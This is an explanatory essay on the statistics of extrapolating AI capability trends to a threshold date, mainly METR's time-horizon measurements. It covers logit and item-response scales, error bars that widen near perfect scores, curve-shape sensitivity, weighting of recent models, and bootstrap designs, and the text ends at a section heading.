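# Uncertainty in predicted dates when AI capability trends are extrapolated to a threshold

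## How test scores become a predicted date

Extrapolating a capability trend means fitting a line through the past test scores of AI models (systems such as GPT-4 or Claude) and extending it to a threshold. The threshold is usually a level of capability that would matter for safety or the economy, such as the ability to do a month of a software engineer's work unaided. The predicted date is when the line reaches that threshold. The method is appealing mainly because developers and governments can plan around a date more easily than around a test score, but the date includes the errors from every step used to produce it.

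The best-known case comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the length of task a model could handle had doubled about every seven months. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, a little over four months. The method has the same four steps whichever test a forecaster starts from:

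1. Score a number of models, released over several years, on a set of tasks.
2. Convert each model's scores into a single number on a scale that has no upper limit.
3. Plot those numbers against the models' release dates and fit a straight line.
4. Pick a threshold on the same scale and solve for the date at which the line meets it.

### Scoring the models

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original paper. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Similar tasks form a task family. For example, the tasks in one family call for crossword puzzles of various sizes, and a model that manages one will probably manage the next.

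Each model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. Where the program returns a finer score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level. METR also pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times (the average on a logarithmic scale) as the length of the task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timing and uses an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

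The forecaster now has a large table of each model's passes and failures, along with how long each task takes a human. The obvious summary of a model's row is its pass rate, the share of attempts it passes, and most published benchmarks report only that.

### Three scales without a ceiling

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but a rising straight line through pass rates eventually does. If the best models score 20%, 50% and 80% on a benchmark in three successive years, the straight line through those scores gives 110% for the fourth year. The scale is also misleading well before the line reaches 100%. Going from 80% to 90% halves the number of failures, and so does going from 98% to 99%, but the second gain looks a tenth as large on a chart of pass rates.

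The simplest repair is to use the logit, or log-odds. For a pass rate p, it is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the number of successes per failure. It is zero at 50% and has no limit in either direction. The three scores above correspond to odds of 1:4, 1:1 and 4:1, so their logits are −1.39, 0 and 1.39. These logits, like the scores themselves, lie exactly on a straight line. Extending the logit line gives a fourth value of 2.77, which is a pass rate of 94%, whereas extending the line through the scores gives an impossible pass rate above 100%.

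Logits do not help much when a benchmark is far too hard or far too easy for the models. GPT-2 and much better models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Scores on real benchmarks also don't always range from 0% to 100%. Guessing gets about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and mistakes in the answer key can hold the top score below 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round the limited reach of any one test by joining 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Their equation is

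score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that undoes the logit, turning any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The fit finds all the abilities and difficulties together, from 1,324 scores of 179 models, so it can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, through other models that link them. The idea comes from item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this theory began as a way to compare students who had sat different exams.

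The ability scale is arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores, so Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of one easy benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the best models gain about 0.55 a year. If there is only one benchmark, with D set to 0 and α set to 1, ability is the logit of the score.

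It is hard to picture what a model with 2.65 units of ability can do. METR's time horizon, the third scale, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the fit predicts that the model will succeed on half its attempts. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the length of time a model can work on its own, as people often assume. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

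A time horizon can be any positive length, and its logarithm can be any number, positive or negative. In base 2, an increase of one in the logarithm means the time horizon has doubled, which makes the scale easy to read.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR's success curve relates a model's chance of passing a task to the task's length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the model passes the task.
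- t is the task's length, in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the steepness of the curve: how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function again.

When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, which matches the definition of h. The base of the logarithm affects only the size of β. In base 2, β is the drop in the logit for each doubling of task length, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original suite. At that value, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

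For a model with a horizon of 1.3 hours (78 minutes) and a β of 0.6, the curve gives a pass rate of σ(0.6), or 65%, on a 39-minute task and 35% on a 2.6-hour task. A 167-hour task is seven doublings above the horizon, so its predicted pass rate is σ(−4.2), about 1.5%. The curve also gives the task length at which the model should succeed 80% of the time, which is about 16 minutes. This is a fifth of the 50% horizon, in agreement with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured.

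For each model separately, a computer searches for the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. Tasks from large families get less weight, so that twenty near-copies of one problem do not dominate the result (METR, 2026). When a benchmark's publisher gives only one overall percentage, that is not enough to determine both h and β, so METR assumes a β of 0.6 and finds only h.

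This fit does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth in METR's chart is an observation about the models rather than an assumption of the curve. The curve does assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and there is some support for this. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks purely from models' results on several benchmarks, and the estimates rose linearly with log human time. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores closely tracked the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

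Nguyen and Fithian found that among METR's tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago. The worry for forecasts is that difficulty may also rise unusually slowly or steeply with length among tasks longer than any in the suite, where no one has data.

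### The line and the date

The third step needs one more equation:

log₂ h = level + slope × time

Time is in years from today. The level is the height of the line today, and the slope is its rise per year, in doublings. The doubling time is one divided by the slope, so a slope of 2 doublings a year means a doubling time of six months. Kwa and colleagues fitted their line by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. (They write β for the slope of this line as well, but it has nothing to do with the β in the success curve.)

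The fourth step turns the equation round:

years until the crossing = (threshold − level) / slope

In an invented example, the trend line stands at 1.3 hours today and the threshold is 167 hours, which is one working month and the level to which Kwa and colleagues extrapolated. On the base-2 scale these are 0.38 and 7.38, so seven doublings remain. With a slope of 2 doublings a year, the trend line crosses the threshold 3.5 years from now. This is not a forecast, because o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, already had a horizon above 1.3 hours.

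The 3.5 years is the time until the trend line reaches 167 hours. Individual models fall above and below the line, so the first model with a 167-hour horizon could be released before or after the line reaches that value.

Both the level and the slope are estimates, so each has a standard error. An estimate's standard error is roughly the typical size of its error. More exactly, it is the standard deviation of the estimates that would result from repeating the whole study many times with fresh data. In the example, the slope has a standard error of 0.25 doublings a year, and today's level has a standard error of 0.5 doublings, a factor of about 1.4 in the time horizon.

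A confidence interval is a range for a fitted quantity such as the slope. If the assumed statistical model is right, the procedure that produces a 95% interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval usually extends about two standard errors to each side, which gives 1.5 to 2.5 doublings a year for the slope and 0.65 to 2.6 hours (a factor of two each way) for the level. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) reports that the same factor of about two has historically been normal for a single model's horizon, but that intervals for recent models are wider.

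A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as the horizon of a model released next year. It is wider than the confidence interval for the line at the same date because it includes both the error in the line and the scatter of individual models around it.

Statisticians can often get these ranges without a formula by using the bootstrap. The computer draws a new dataset from the original with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all, and then repeats the entire fit. It does this thousands of times (Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 rounds), and the middle 95% of the resulting estimates form the interval.

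### Where error enters

1. In the scoring, chance plays a part in every attempt, and a different set of tasks would have produced different pass rates. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this widened the intervals on horizons by 14% but moved the doubling time by less than 10%.
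2. In the conversion to an unlimited scale, the success curve may have the wrong shape. This matters most for the strongest models, which fail too few tasks to show where their success runs out. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite.
3. In the fitting of the line, there are only a dozen or two frontier models to work with, and the forecaster has to decide which of them to include and how far back to start. The straight line is itself an assumption. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same task results, four different shapes of trend fit the past equally well and then diverge.
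4. In the solving for a date, the errors in the level and the slope pass through a division. The threshold brings an uncertainty of its own, since nobody knows exactly which time horizon corresponds to the capability that people are worried about. And the trend may speed up or slow down after the last data point.

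## Why error bars grow when a model passes or fails almost everything

Suppose a model passes 98 of 100 tasks. With another set of 100 equally hard tasks, it could easily have passed 96 or 99. These results look nearly the same on a chart of pass rates, but the logit is 3.2 for 96 passes and 4.6 for 99. If the trend rises 1.5 logits a year, that gap equals eleven months of progress.

### The standard error of a logit

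If a model has the same probability p of passing each of n independent tasks, its observed pass rate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For 100 tasks, this is 5 percentage points at a pass rate of 50% and 1.4 points at 98%. So the pass rate itself becomes more precise as it nears 100%.

The logit becomes less precise, because it stretches the ends of the scale. A small change in p changes ln(p/(1−p)) by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much, which is 4 times at 50% and 51 times at 98%. Multiplying the standard error of the pass rate by this factor gives

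standard error of the logit ≈ 1/√(np(1−p))

For 100 independent tasks and a trend of 1.5 logits a year, the formula works out as follows.

| Pass rate | Standard error of the pass rate | Standard error of the logit | The same error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 | 0.13 years |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.33 | 0.22 years |
| 98% | 1.4 points | 0.71 | 0.48 years |
| 99% | 1.0 points | 1.0 | 0.67 years |

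The last column gives the error in placing a single model on the trend, which is about seven weeks at a 50% pass rate and nearly six months at 98%. Swapping p and 1−p leaves the formula unchanged, so a model that passes 2% of the tasks has the same standard error as one that passes 98%.

When p is close to 1, np(1−p) is roughly the number of tasks the model fails, so the precision of a high score depends on the number of failures. At a pass rate of 98%, 100 tasks estimate the logit about as precisely as eight tasks that the model passes half the time. A tester would need about 1,280 tasks to reduce the standard error at 98% to 0.20.

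Real benchmarks have more uncertainty than the formula gives, because their tasks are not independent. METR's tasks, for example, come from only about 80 families, according to its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions.

### Perfect scores and zeros

A model that passes all 100 of 100 tasks has a logit of ln(100/0), which is infinite, and one that passes none has a logit of minus infinity. Dropping such a model from the chart biases the trend, because it removes the strongest or weakest model in the data. Several methods can keep it in, but they give noticeably different answers for a perfect score on 100 tasks.

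| Method | Central estimate (logits) | 95% interval (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Add half a success and half a failure | 5.3 | 2.5 to 8.1 |
| Wilson interval | none | 3.3 upwards |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 5.0 | 3.3 to 8.3 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 6.1 | 3.7 to 12.2 |
| Binomial likelihood | none | 3.9 upwards |

Adding half a success and half a failure makes the logit ln(100.5/0.5), or 5.3. One half is a good choice when there are many passes and failures, because it removes most of the bias in the estimated logit. For a perfect score, though, the result depends mostly on the constant chosen. Adding 0.1 to each count gives 6.9, and adding 1 gives 4.6. On the example trend, the choice among these constants moves the model by a year and a half.

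The Wilson interval contains every pass rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated at p instead of at the observed score. For 98 passes in 100 attempts, it runs from 93.0% to 99.5%. For 100 passes, it runs from 96.3% to 100%, so it has no upper limit on the logit scale. This interval describes the evidence fairly, but a least-squares program cannot use it as a data point.

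A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution for p set before anyone sees the scores, and updates it with the results. The uniform prior treats every pass rate as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0% and 100%. For a perfect score, the two intervals have nearly the same lower end, because it depends mostly on the 100 passes. Their upper ends are 3.9 logits apart, or 2.6 years on the example trend, because a perfect score doesn't limit how good the model could be and the upper limit comes only from the prior.

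The last method never converts the score to a logit. It fits the trend line to the counts themselves, by searching for the level and slope that make the observed passes and failures most likely. A model with k passes contributes this to the log-likelihood (the logarithm of that probability, leaving out a constant):

k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p), where p = σ(level + slope × time)

For a perfect score out of 100, the log-likelihood is 100 ln p, where p is the pass rate the line predicts. Raising the line from 3 logits to 4 at that model's release date increases the log-likelihood by 3.0, while raising it from 5 to 6 increases it by only 0.4. A perfect score therefore raises the fitted line if it is too low but has almost no effect once the line is high enough. Fitting this way also avoids making up a finite logit for the perfect score.

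This makes the binomial likelihood the best of the five for fitting a trend, as long as the fit includes an extra term for models' real departures from the trend. Without that term, the fit assumes that every model sits exactly on the line and that all the remaining scatter is luck on the tasks. Real models also differ from the trend for other reasons, such as their size or training, so the interval for the slope will be too narrow.

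Even a perfect score is limited evidence of very high reliability, which is also why nobody publishes horizons at that level. A run of 300 passes only shows, with 95% confidence, that the pass rate is at least 99%, because a model with a 99% pass rate would manage such a run 5% of the time. METR similarly estimates in its note on the limits of time horizons that measuring 99% horizons would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be broken. If 2% were, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

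### Fisher information

Ability scales from item response theory follow a more general form of the same rule. A model of ability θ passes task j with probability p_j = σ(a_j(θ − b_j)), where b_j is the task's difficulty and a_j is its steepness, or discrimination.

To see how precisely the results fix θ, take the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ. It is the sum over tasks of a_j(x_j − p_j), where x_j is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The variance of this sum is the Fisher information:

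I(θ) = Σ a_j² p_j(1 − p_j)

If the difficulties and discriminations are known, the standard error of the estimated ability is about 1/√I(θ). When all the difficulties are equal and every a_j is 1, I(θ) equals np(1−p), so the standard error is about 1/√(np(1−p)), the same as for the logit.

The most informative task for a model is one it passes half the time. Higher discrimination makes such a task more informative, but it also narrows the range of models for which the task is useful. Suppose two tasks are equally difficult, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other has a discrimination of 1. For a model whose ability equals their difficulty, the first task provides four times as much information as the second. For a model 2 units more able, the first provides a third less information than the second.

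METR's success curve has this form too, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a 90-minute task gives about half as much information about the horizon as a 12-hour task, a 22-minute task gives 18% as much, and a 6-minute task gives 6%. The standard error of the horizon would be 0.47 doublings (a factor of 1.4) with fifty independent 12-hour tasks and 1.1 doublings (a factor of 2.2) with fifty independent 22-minute tasks.

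METR also has to estimate the curve's slope, β, from the same results, which widens the error bars further. If nearly all the tasks are shorter than the horizon, a shallow curve with a long horizon and a steep curve with a shorter one can fit the results about equally well.

### The intervals METR has published

METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. The 95% interval, bootstrapped over tasks and attempts, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's note adds that the true value could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours for all its author knows.

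In January 2026, METR moved to its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. This drop would be expected, because most of the old suite was too easy for the model, and tasks that are too easy add little Fisher information.

The error bars widened again with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table compares this result with METR's January results for three older models on the same suite.

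| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2h 1m | 1h 14m to 3h 21m | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3h 34m | 1h 57m to 8h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5h 20m | 2h 50m to 12h 9m | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12h | 5.3h to 66h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The error bars grow mostly on the upper side. Opus 4.6 succeeded on many tasks of moderate length, which rules out a short horizon, but it failed too few long tasks to rule out a long one. Its interval spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly sixteen months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

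Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the suite that take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four that it solved on all six attempts. The difficulty estimates for these tasks are also weaker than for the rest because, as Cotra notes, people have completed and timed only five of the 19. The lengths of the others are estimates.

A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models the change was only 5–10%. The drop came almost entirely from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which involve machine-learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed 0–50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 passed 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores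 are legitimate, but the 12-hour estimate still depends heavily on those four tasks.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and issued the warning about measurements above 16 hours. Because the suite had no task longer than 30 hours, it could not distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon.

Harder tasks would make the strongest models measurable again, but only until models passed nearly all of those too. At a 131-day doubling time, two doublings take less than nine months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were still getting harder to measure.

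Other suites have had the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested an OpenAI model on tasks it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model passed almost everything, so the paper could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes.

Cotra considers widening intervals an advantage of the time horizon. On an ordinary benchmark, the interval around a pass rate shrinks as the score approaches 100%, even though testers become less able to tell how capable the model is. Cotra is right that the time horizon is the better scale in this respect, but the width of its interval still depends on the curve that METR fits and doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

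### When the curve's shape decides the answer

When a model's horizon is in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, tasks on both sides of it constrain the curve. When the horizon is near the long end, METR has to find the 50% point largely by extending the curve from shorter tasks, so the estimate is sensitive to the curve's steepness, β. If a curve passes through a 90% success rate on one-hour tasks, a β of 0.6 puts the 50% point at 12.7 hours. Lowering β by 8%, to 0.55, lengthens the horizon by a quarter, to 15.9 hours.

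A mistake of this kind affected METR's published figures. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included regularization, a penalty on large parameter values meant to keep fits stable. METR subtracted β² from a scaled log-likelihood, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This moved the 50% point to longer tasks for strong models, whose results lie mostly on tasks shorter than their horizons, and to shorter tasks for weak models. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

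Easy tasks cause a more persistent problem. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail one. A single failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the predicted chance of success was 99.9%, but by only 3.0 if it was 95%. Fitting the curve therefore favors a shallower slope, which puts the 50% point at a longer task length.

METR tested the size of this effect by counting every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. This implies that β rose from about 0.4 to about 0.65. The same change made little difference to the 50% horizons of other models, which were further below the length of the suite's longest tasks.

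A few mistakes on trivial tasks added three hours to the estimate for the best model. That increase is hard to defend as a measurement of what the model could do on long tasks.

METR then tried a range of other curves on the same results:

- a logistic curve with one β for all models
- a logistic curve multiplied by 0.995, so that some failures on easy tasks are always expected
- Cauchy and Weibull curves, which have different tails
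- a logistic curve fitted by least squares, which makes surprising failures less costly
- smoothing methods that assume no particular formula.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods differ by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives give recent models a 50% horizon up to 35% shorter than the standard fit does, and an 80% horizon up to 100% longer.

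METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, refitting each curve and predicting the missing results. The logistic curve with a single β predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model adds enough noise to outweigh the benefit. Several other curves, including the standard fit, came close, so the test does not settle which curve is best. Nguyen and Fithian changed a different assumption, the linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and their horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

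A factor of 1.5 is about two and a half months of progress at a 131-day doubling time, which is small compared with the sixteen months that the interval for Opus 4.6 spans. But the bootstrap would not reveal this difference, because every round fits the same kind of curve. If that curve exaggerates the horizon of a model near the end of the suite, most rounds will too. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain and probably somewhat high, since most of the alternatives give a lower figure.

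### How much the newest models should count

The newest points on the forecaster's chart are therefore the least certain. Ordinary least squares, which Kwa and colleagues used, counts every model equally. Weighted least squares multiplies each point's squared distance from the line by a weight, usually one divided by the square of the point's standard error. If the trend is a straight line and luck on the tasks is the only source of scatter, these weights give the most precise estimate of the line.

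They also give almost no weight to the models that a forecaster cares about most. In an invented example, a developer releases one model a year and tests each on 100 independent tasks. The logits rise by 1.0 in each of the first two years and by 1.9 in the third.

| Year | Passes | Logit | Standard error | Share of weight, by precision | Share of weight, with scatter included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
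| 0 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 44% | 31% |
| 1 | 73 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 34% | 30% |
| 2 | 88 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 18% | 26% |
| 3 | 98 | 3.89 | 0.71 | 3% | 12% |

A line fitted to the four scores with equal weights rises 1.27 logits a year and reaches a threshold of 5 logits (a 99.3% pass rate) 1.1 years after the newest model. Weighting the same scores by their precision lowers the slope to 1.09 logits a year and delays the predicted crossing by six months, to 1.6 years after the newest model.

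The slower forecast is better if the 98 passes in year 3 were luck, because it was then right to discount them. But if progress really had sped up, the weighted fit mostly missed it. Four scores are too few to tell which happened, and weighting the scores this way amounts to assuming luck.

Equal weights have the opposite weakness. The last point strongly affects any line that extends beyond it. In this example, if the newest model's score is one logit too high, the unweighted line is also one logit too high a year later, while the precision-weighted line is only 0.36 logits too high. An unweighted forecast therefore reflects an acceleration sooner, but it also absorbs nearly all the noise in a nearly perfect score.

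Precision weights also go wrong because forecasters usually calculate them from the observed scores. If a model's true pass rate is 98%, a lucky 99 passes out of 100 gives it a weight of 0.99, while an unlucky 96 gives it a weight of 3.84. The unlucky result counts almost four times as much, so the fitted line is too low for strong models on average. Calculating the weights from the fitted line, and refitting until the line stops changing, removes this bias. A binomial likelihood fit does this automatically.

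It is better to add the ordinary scatter of models around the trend to each point's variance before calculating the weights. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the newest model's share of the weight rises from 3% to 12%, and the line reaches the threshold in 1.3 years. Measurement precision now affects the weights less, because even a perfectly measured model might be half a logit off the trend. But the forecaster has to estimate the scatter from the same short list of models.

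Forecasters face the same choice with METR's horizons. The interval widths imply a standard error of about 0.37 doublings for o3 and 0.93 for Opus 4.6, so precision weights would count Opus 4.6 about a sixth as much as o3. Allowing for half a doubling of scatter around the trend would raise that to about a third. Neither weight reflects how lopsided the interval for Opus 4.6 is, since a single standard error makes a horizon of 66 hours much less plausible than the interval does. A forecaster can keep the lopsidedness by fitting the trend directly to the passes and failures. Where that is impractical, it helps to run the fit both with and without precision weights, because a large gap between the two dates means that the forecast depends on one or two models that pass almost every task in the test.

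## Resampling tasks, attempts or models: what each bootstrap measures

For models released between 2019 and 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. Their bootstrap resamples tasks and attempts but not models, so the interval measures how much the doubling time might have changed if METR had given the same 12 frontier models a different test. It leaves out how much the result depends on which models developers happened to release.

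### METR's hierarchical bootstrap

METR's bootstrap is hierarchical because attempts belong to tasks, and tasks belong to families. One round has five steps:

1. Draw task families at random with replacement, as many as the suite contains.
2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as the family has, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, redraw each model's attempts (usually eight) in the same way.
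4. Recalculate the family weights and refit every model's success curve, which gives each model a new horizon.
5. Fit a new trend line through the horizons and record its doubling time.

After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the doubling times form the interval. Calculating when each trend line crosses a threshold also gives a distribution of crossing dates.

METR's newer suite has 79 task families, and an average bootstrap round includes about 50 of them. Each family has between 1 and 20 tasks. If the bootstrap drew individual tasks instead of families, it would count 20 crossword puzzles from one family as 20 separate pieces of evidence about how models handle tasks of that length.

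Within a bootstrap round, every model must be scored on the same resampled tasks, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. In the first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the average correlation between two models' results across tasks was 0.73, or 0.40 after adjusting for task length. An easy draw therefore raises all the horizons together, and much of that error cancels in the slope of the trend.

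To compute the interval around a single model's horizon, METR bootstraps each model separately, which is fine for that purpose. But a forecaster who fitted trend lines through separately drawn horizons would lose the cancellation, and the interval for the slope would be too wide. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (2026), which compares ways to cut short a model's reasoning, avoids this problem by using one draw of questions for all six models in each of its 10,000 rounds, then drawing 16 attempts per model and question.

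Redrawing at all three levels makes the interval a little too wide. A task's recorded pass rate already includes the chance variation in its attempts, so redrawing the attempts counts that variation twice. Redrawing tasks within a redrawn family likewise counts the variation among tasks twice. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reanalysed METR's individual attempts and avoided this double counting by redrawing only the families.

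### What changes in each kind of resampling

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much different sources of error shift the date when the trend line reaches a one-month horizon. They perturbed the data 10,000 times in each of five ways.

| What changes | What stays fixed | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The models | What would another test of the same kind have shown? |
| Attempts | The tasks and the models | What would a rerun of the same test have shown? |
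| Models | The tasks | What would another history of releases have shown? |
| Weighting and regularization | All the data | Would another analyst have reached the same date? |
| Human times | The models' passes and failures | What if the people METR timed had been faster or slower? |

The weighting row covers ten combinations of settings, with and without the lower weights for large families and with regularization strengths from 0.01 to 0.2. For the human times, each task's length was multiplied by a random factor whose spread matched that of real timings.

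The paper shows the results as a box plot. The boxes cover the middle half of the dates, and the whiskers cover the middle 80%. The paper gives no numbers for the individual rows, but it attributes most of the spread to tasks and attempts. All the sources of uncertainty combined give an 80% interval about two years wide.

The row for human times probably understates the error they introduce, because the perturbation assumes that each task's error is independent. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Independent errors partly average out across tasks, but the errors would not average out if experts overestimated most of the long tasks.

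### What another test showed

The task bootstrap simulates re-estimating the trend with a different sample of tasks. METR did something close to this in January 2026, when it kept 155 of its 170 tasks, revising some of them, and added 73 new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (interval 107 to 161).

The new estimate is only just inside the old interval. As METR points out, that interval reflects the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, whereas two-thirds of the new suite came from the old one. If the added tasks were a random draw from the same population, the overlap should have kept the typical change in the slope to roughly 0.6 of the old standard error, but the slope changed by about two standard errors.

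METR also reran the attempts on new software and had results for fewer models. But it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The bootstrap cannot allow for that difference because it only resamples the tasks METR already had. The 166-to-240-day interval is therefore too narrow as a guide to the results of a different team's test.

### Private tasks and the definition of a family

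The result for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the bootstrap depends on the family labels. The model's horizon is 40% lower when measured only on METR's private tasks, mainly because those exclude the five RE-Bench tasks. METR has published all five, but only 28 of the 157 tasks in HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, and one of the 66 very short tasks.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes the private-task result of 7.2 hours. But judging by their names, the five RE-Bench tasks count as five families. With 79 families, only 0.6% of bootstrap rounds leave out all five. If METR had labelled them as one family, 37% of rounds would leave them all out.

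These five tasks should count as one family if a model that masters one is likely to master the others. Opus 4.6 improved sharply on four of them at once, and METR notes that it is particularly good at optimization tasks. The five are probably closer to one family than to five separate ones, so the lower end of the published interval is probably too high.

### Why extra attempts add little information

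If a model makes eight independent attempts at a task as long as its horizon, it will pass all eight or fail all eight less than 1% of the time. Unanimous results are more common across the whole suite because most tasks are much shorter or longer than the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian calculated in October 2026 that independent attempts would give unanimous results for about 60% of model–task pairs, but the actual figure was 83%.

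Zhao's estimates can be used to work out how much a repeated attempt adds. Zhao plotted the chance of passing a task on both of two attempts against the task's length, and compared this curve with the usual one for a single attempt. Under Zhao's assumptions, the two curves have the same shape, but the curve for passing twice is shifted towards shorter tasks, by 0.66 doublings of task length for the median model on the newer suite.

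With a β of 0.6, a model that attempts a task as long as its horizon therefore passes twice with probability σ(−0.6 × 0.66), or 40%. Independent attempts would give 25%. This implies a correlation ρ between attempts of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.25, or about 0.6. When n attempts at each task have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about the model's average pass rate as this number of attempts on separate tasks:

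n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight attempts at the same task provide about as much information as 1.5 independent attempts, and eighty provide about as much as 1.6. Doubling the number of tasks would therefore double METR's information about a model's horizon, while making ten times as many attempts at each task would add almost nothing. Because attempts at the same task are correlated, the bootstrap has to keep them together. Resampling attempts individually would make the interval for the pass rate on such tasks too narrow by a factor of about 2.3.

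The agreement most likely arises because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so a model nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others. It could also arise because attempts launched together share faults in the computing setup. Zhao checked this by comparing pairs of attempts from the same batch with pairs from different batches. The extra correlation within batches was −0.04 on the newer suite (interval −0.18 to 0.09) and 0.01 on the older one (interval −0.11 to 0.12). The check has little power to detect a small effect, but it makes a large one unlikely.

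Nguyen and Fithian add a parameter to the fit for the correlation between attempts, which reduces the weight of model–task pairs with many attempts.

### The pull of the oldest models

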